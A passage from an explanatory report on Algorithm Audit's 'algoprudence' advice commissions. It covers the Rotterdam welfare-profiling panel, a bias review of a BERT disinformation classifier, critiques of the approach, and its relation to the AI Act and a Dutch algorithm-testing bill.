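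Parie speaks alone in the 2021 *Volkskrant* piece and in a few quotations in SIDN's article. He told SIDN that fairness means more than excluding prejudice and also requires a process "in which all stakeholders have a voice". That includes settling who in an organisation decides when to use an algorithm and who checks that it is fair. In the same article, Voogt warns against leaving such questions to technocrats "behind closed doors".

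### What the law and statistics leave open

Dutch administrative law requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, prepare them with care and act without bias. Meuwese and colleagues applied these three principles to two algorithms for checking welfare claims. From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used XGBoost, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, to score existing recipients on more than 60 characteristics. Amsterdam's pilot, which began in 2022, scored new applications with a model that calculates points for each characteristic and adds them up. An official could see how many points someone's income had contributed to the total, but not how the model had arrived at that number. Amsterdam decided in early 2024 not to adopt the model.

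The duty to give reasons doesn't settle whether Amsterdam's partial explanation is good enough. The duty of care requires a suitable method, but Rotterdam's only stated reason for choosing XGBoost was that it had performed best in tests. The ban on bias clearly counts against Rotterdam's training data, which represented young people poorly. The ban is less helpful for judging proxy variables, because almost any characteristic correlates to some degree with a protected one, so somebody still has to decide how much correlation is too much.

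Meuwese and her co-authors did not expect courts, legislators or the regulator to fill these gaps soon. Courts depend on the few cases that reach them, and they assess an algorithm only as part of ruling on whether a decision was lawful. Legislators leave technical detail to others. The regulator had promised to explain the norms but had done little to explain them by 2024.

In the 2023 talk, Voogt put the number of fairness measures at 80, and some of them conflict. Suppose 20 of 100 people in one group have broken a rule and 10 of 100 in another. An algorithm that makes no errors would select 20 and 10, which fails demographic parity because the rates differ. To select 15 from each group, it would have to miss five rule-breakers in the first and select five innocent people in the second. Statistics can't determine which outcome is fairer, and even after choosing a measure, the tester must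 decide how large a gap to accept.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights likewise treats quantitative methods as only one part of a test for discrimination in *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026).

The three board members therefore want society to set the norms, not private auditors alone. This conclusion needs further argument, because parliament could also choose between values, and it has a democratic mandate that no panel of experts can match. Meuwese and colleagues reply that the right balance varies too much from case to case for a general law to set it.

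### How an advice commission works

Algorithm Audit's alternative is the normative advice commission. The foundation picks a case, studies it and writes a problem statement that sets out the ethical questions and their legal and technical background. A panel then discusses the questions, and the foundation turns the discussion into written advice for the panel's members to approve. It publishes both documents under a case number.

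Algoprudence is the body of advice that builds up in this way. The board members told the European AI & Society Fund that others can learn from it, challenge it or reuse it. For instance, a city planning a similar algorithm might adopt a panel's reasoning, and a critic might publish a rebuttal. Meuwese and colleagues also imagine scholars annotating the advice, as lawyers do with court rulings. They distinguish algoprudence from a collection of "best practices", which only have to work, because a panel has to argue that its answer is right.

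The Rotterdam algorithm was one of the first cases Algorithm Audit took up. The city had not commissioned the work. Algorithm Audit chose the case partly because journalists had obtained unusually detailed documents through freedom of information requests. Five panel members met in Rotterdam on 30 June 2023, and Algorithm Audit published their advice that November as *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023). The panel concluded that a municipality may use an algorithm to select welfare recipients for re-examination, but only under strict conditions.

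The panel judged 17 characteristics, accepting six and rejecting eleven. These are some of its verdicts:

| Characteristic | Verdict | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Missing an appointment without notice | Accepted | Has a reasonable link to the purpose of the check |
| Age | Accepted | Cities already exempt people above pension age |
| Postcode | Rejected | Proxy for origin, and often not a free choice |
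| Low literacy | Rejected | Proxy for origin, though it may predict mistakes |
| Assertiveness | Rejected | Depends on an official's subjective impression |
| Work experience by sector | Rejected | The job market changes, so old data may mislead |

The panel's verdict on low literacy depends on what happens to people after they are selected. People who read poorly may make more mistakes on a form, so a city that wanted to help them would have good reason to look for them. But the panel assumed a stricter check, which recipients find stressful and can experience as an accusation. In that case, it thought the risk of discrimination outweighed the benefit.

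The panel also rejected XGBoost as too hard to explain. The city could tell a resident only that some share of the decision trees had selected them for their age and another share for their living situation. With a simpler profile, the city could name the age range and type of household, and the resident could dispute them. Whatever the method, the panel wanted cities to rotate their profiles and keep checking random samples. Otherwise the magnifying-glass effect seen in DUO's checks could grow, as the algorithm learns to score a heavily checked group even higher.

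SIM card type was not among the Rotterdam characteristics. The board members mentioned it when describing the foundation's advice on risk profiling in general. They said SIM card type and postcode were both unsuitable because they act as proxies for ethnicity. For example, if recent immigrants buy prepaid cards more often than other people do, a model that treats prepaid cards as a warning sign will give immigrants higher scores. The board members gave no figures for the correlation, so the interview alone does not show how strong the proxy is.

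### A classifier for disinformation

Another panel, of six AI experts, reviewed a program that labels Twitter messages as true or false. OECD's *Higher-dimensional bias in a BERT-based disinformation classifier* (2024) describes the case. The program used BERT, a language model that can be trained to sort texts, and the reviewers had trained it themselves on the Twitter1516 dataset. The panel was therefore judging a test case, not the software Twitter used to moderate messages.

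Algorithm Audit first ran its bias detection tool, which looked for groups of similar users whose messages the program misjudged unusually often. It found two patterns:

- In a cluster of 249, the program labelled true content as false 8 percentage points more often. These users tended to have verified accounts and more followers.
- In a cluster of 46, it labelled false content as true 13 percentage points more often. These users tended to be unverified and to have fewer followers.

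The panel found no direct link between these features and a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, but warned that verification and follower numbers could be proxies for social and economic status. Most members considered it worse to label true content as false than to miss false content, because this restricts free expression and treats the writer unfairly. But where human moderators check the flagged messages, the panel advised first reducing the number of false messages that the program misses. The two views are compatible because moderators can clear wrongly flagged messages but never see the missed ones.

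The panel accepted the unequal treatment under certain conditions. Prominent users can spread disinformation further, so closer scrutiny of them may be reasonable, but the panel did not want this to harm journalists. It called for monitoring, clear explanations and a way to appeal. It also proposed numerical limits on misclassification but did not set any. This left the companies to decide how large a gap is too large, a question that a panel is supposed to help answer.

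The evidence was also weak in places. In a cluster of 46 messages, a gap of 13 percentage points amounts to about six messages at most. The OECD entry describes the data and method as robust enough against random noise, but it mentions no separate test data like those in the later DUO study.

### Objections to algoprudence

Meuwese and colleagues themselves raise the objection that binding rules might be better, since nobody has to follow the advice. They agree that legislation could be more concrete but think that a statutory ban on XGBoost, for example, would be too rigid, since the method may suit another situation or become easier to explain. They expect advice to have an effect without legal force. Professionals who know the prevailing view will need a good reason to depart from it, especially if the law makes them document their choices. A judge may be less forgiving of an agency that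 ignored available advice, and politicians can use it to question an agency. This depends on people knowing the advice and taking it seriously. In 2024 the three could offer only anecdotal evidence that other organisations were already using the Rotterdam advice.

Algorithm Audit's role as convenor is a more awkward problem, because in the Rotterdam case it chose the algorithm, framed the questions and drafted the answer. The panel consisted of two academics, an alderman from Tilburg, the ombudsman for the Amsterdam region and a researcher from the Rotterdam ombudsman's office. The board members had told their funder that panels include an algorithm's developers and people subject to it, but none of the five took part as either. Algorithm Audit did consult welfare recipients and the city beforehand, so they had a say in the questions but not in the verdict. One member, the ombudsman Munish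 Ramlal, had also inspired the word "algoprudence".

Algorithm Audit names its panel members and publishes its problem statements, so outsiders can at least see how it framed a case. Meuwese and colleagues leave open whether anyone may issue such advice or only bodies recognised in advance. They do not insist on the foundation's own format and say that acceptance will depend on a careful procedure, though a careful procedure would not settle who should choose the panel.

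Case-by-case advice is also slow. Rotterdam had stopped using its algorithm two years before the panel met, and publication took another five months. Meanwhile, members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann write in *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen* that 14 Dutch ministries have identified 273 high-impact algorithms. The foundation proposes reusing earlier advice. Amsterdam, for instance, could have applied the Rotterdam reasoning to its own pilot. But an agency can't simply copy a verdict, because a characteristic may be ethically acceptable and still be useless for the task. The Rotterdam panel accepted age as a criterion, while the DUO investigation found too little evidence that age predicted misuse of the student grant.

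The state commission against discrimination and racism rejects the premise that governments should profile people under certain conditions. Its subcommittee on profiling, chaired by Sennay Ghebreab and Linnet Taylor, had taken that position by May 2026, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026). Much depends on whether agencies can meet strict conditions in practice, and Meuwese and colleagues concede that agencies find it hard to put the necessary safeguards in place.

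Parie would probably reply first by pointing to what would replace the algorithm. On 14 February 2024 the Amsterdam newspaper *Het Parool* published *Onderzoek vooringenomenheid van zowel algoritme als ambtenaar* (Djwalapersad and Parie, 2024), whose title calls for research into bias in both the algorithm and the official. Meuwese and colleagues cite it for the point that anyone who measures bias in an algorithm should also examine the alternative, such as selection by hand. The DUO follow-up three months later gave this some support, because staff had widened the disparity far more than the algorithm had. The argument is weaker when the alternative is random checks, which avoid both sources of bias but find fewer violations.

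### Certification and the AI Act

The board members say they cannot certify algorithms without agreed criteria, which would have to cover discrimination law, data protection and technical quality. They welcome European work on technical standards but doubt that it can settle ethical questions.

The AI Act relies heavily on such standards. It borrows its approach from product safety law, under which a manufacturer shows that a product meets harmonised standards (common European specifications). Meuwese and colleagues expect these standards to be mostly technical and, where fundamental rights are at stake, to prescribe procedures at most. They also object that largely private organisations write the standards and sell access to them, though they note that a European court ruling of March 2024 might change this. A panel at CPDP, a privacy conference in Brussels, discussed a related concern.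 According to CPDP's *Decentralizing AI fairness decisions*, regulators under the Act rely on self-control, which can leave a company's data scientists to resolve conflicts between values.

Algorithm Audit has joined Dutch and European standards groups, including those of CEN-CENELEC, which writes standards for the AI Act. It argues there for mandatory stakeholder panels. Such a rule could work without agreed criteria for fairness, because it would specify who takes part and let them judge the system. The drawback is that two panels could reach opposite conclusions about similar systems even though both developers had followed the rule.

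The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the standards were not ready. The duties for uses such as public benefits would then start no later than December 2027. But many Dutch profiling algorithms fall outside these duties, whenever they start. The Act does not cover systems whose rules are written entirely by people, and Six Dijkstra and Kathmann write that only 13 of the ministries' 273 high-impact algorithms count as high-risk AI. The Act presumably would not have covered DUO's hand-written formula either.

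Dutch organisations have tried to fill the gap with their own guideline. In June 2026 the standards body NEN published practical guidance on profiling algorithms for the public sector, according to TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026). TNO helped develop the guidance. Algorithm Audit belongs to Dutch standards groups, but that alone does not show that it contributed to the guidance.

### A bill on testing algorithms

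The foundation contributed to a bill by two members of parliament, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann. The bill would require public bodies to test risk profiling algorithms for discrimination, publish the results in a national register and tell people when profiling had played a part in a decision about them. The two members wrote the explanatory memorandum on the government's consultation website, so it is not a statement by Parie or a response from Algorithm Audit, but they credit the foundation's advice and support for the text and content of the bill. The memorandum cites a government letter of September 2025, so it dates from that month or later.

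It also cites Parie's 2024 article on algoprudence and *Praktische handvatten voor empirisch toezicht op profileringsalgoritmes* ("Practical guidance for empirical supervision of profiling algorithms"), which he wrote with Y. Remmits, B. Hekkelman and M. Kattenberg. The second article appeared in 2025 in *Tijdschrift voor Toezicht*, a journal on regulatory supervision. The members of parliament cite it to support their claim that tests can reveal whether an algorithm with known proxy variables has a discriminatory effect.

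The bill partly fits Parie's argument in the 2024 article, where he welcomed laws that make agencies document their choices. The bill combines measurements with a qualitative test and a judgement of proportionality, but its sponsors also promise a standard method that can establish scientifically whether an algorithm discriminates. In describing its own tool in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Algorithm Audit cautions that measurements alone cannot establish whether an algorithm discriminates. The DUO paper includes the same caution.

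### Talks and expert roles

Parie also addresses specialists and officials. In the November 2023 podcast, he and Catalina Goanta, an associate professor at Utrecht University, discussed audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. PubAffairs Bruxelles lists technical standards and the links with the AI Act among the topics but does not report what either said. Algorithm Audit later organised a CPDP panel, *Empirical methods for fairer AI*, on the lessons of the DUO case.

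EIPA, which trains public officials, describes its external expert Parie as able to connect legal reasoning with numbers. In its profile of him, EIPA argues that parliaments, regulators and courts must oversee new technologies but often lack the expertise to do so. No public statement by Parie on the risks of the most advanced AI systems was found.
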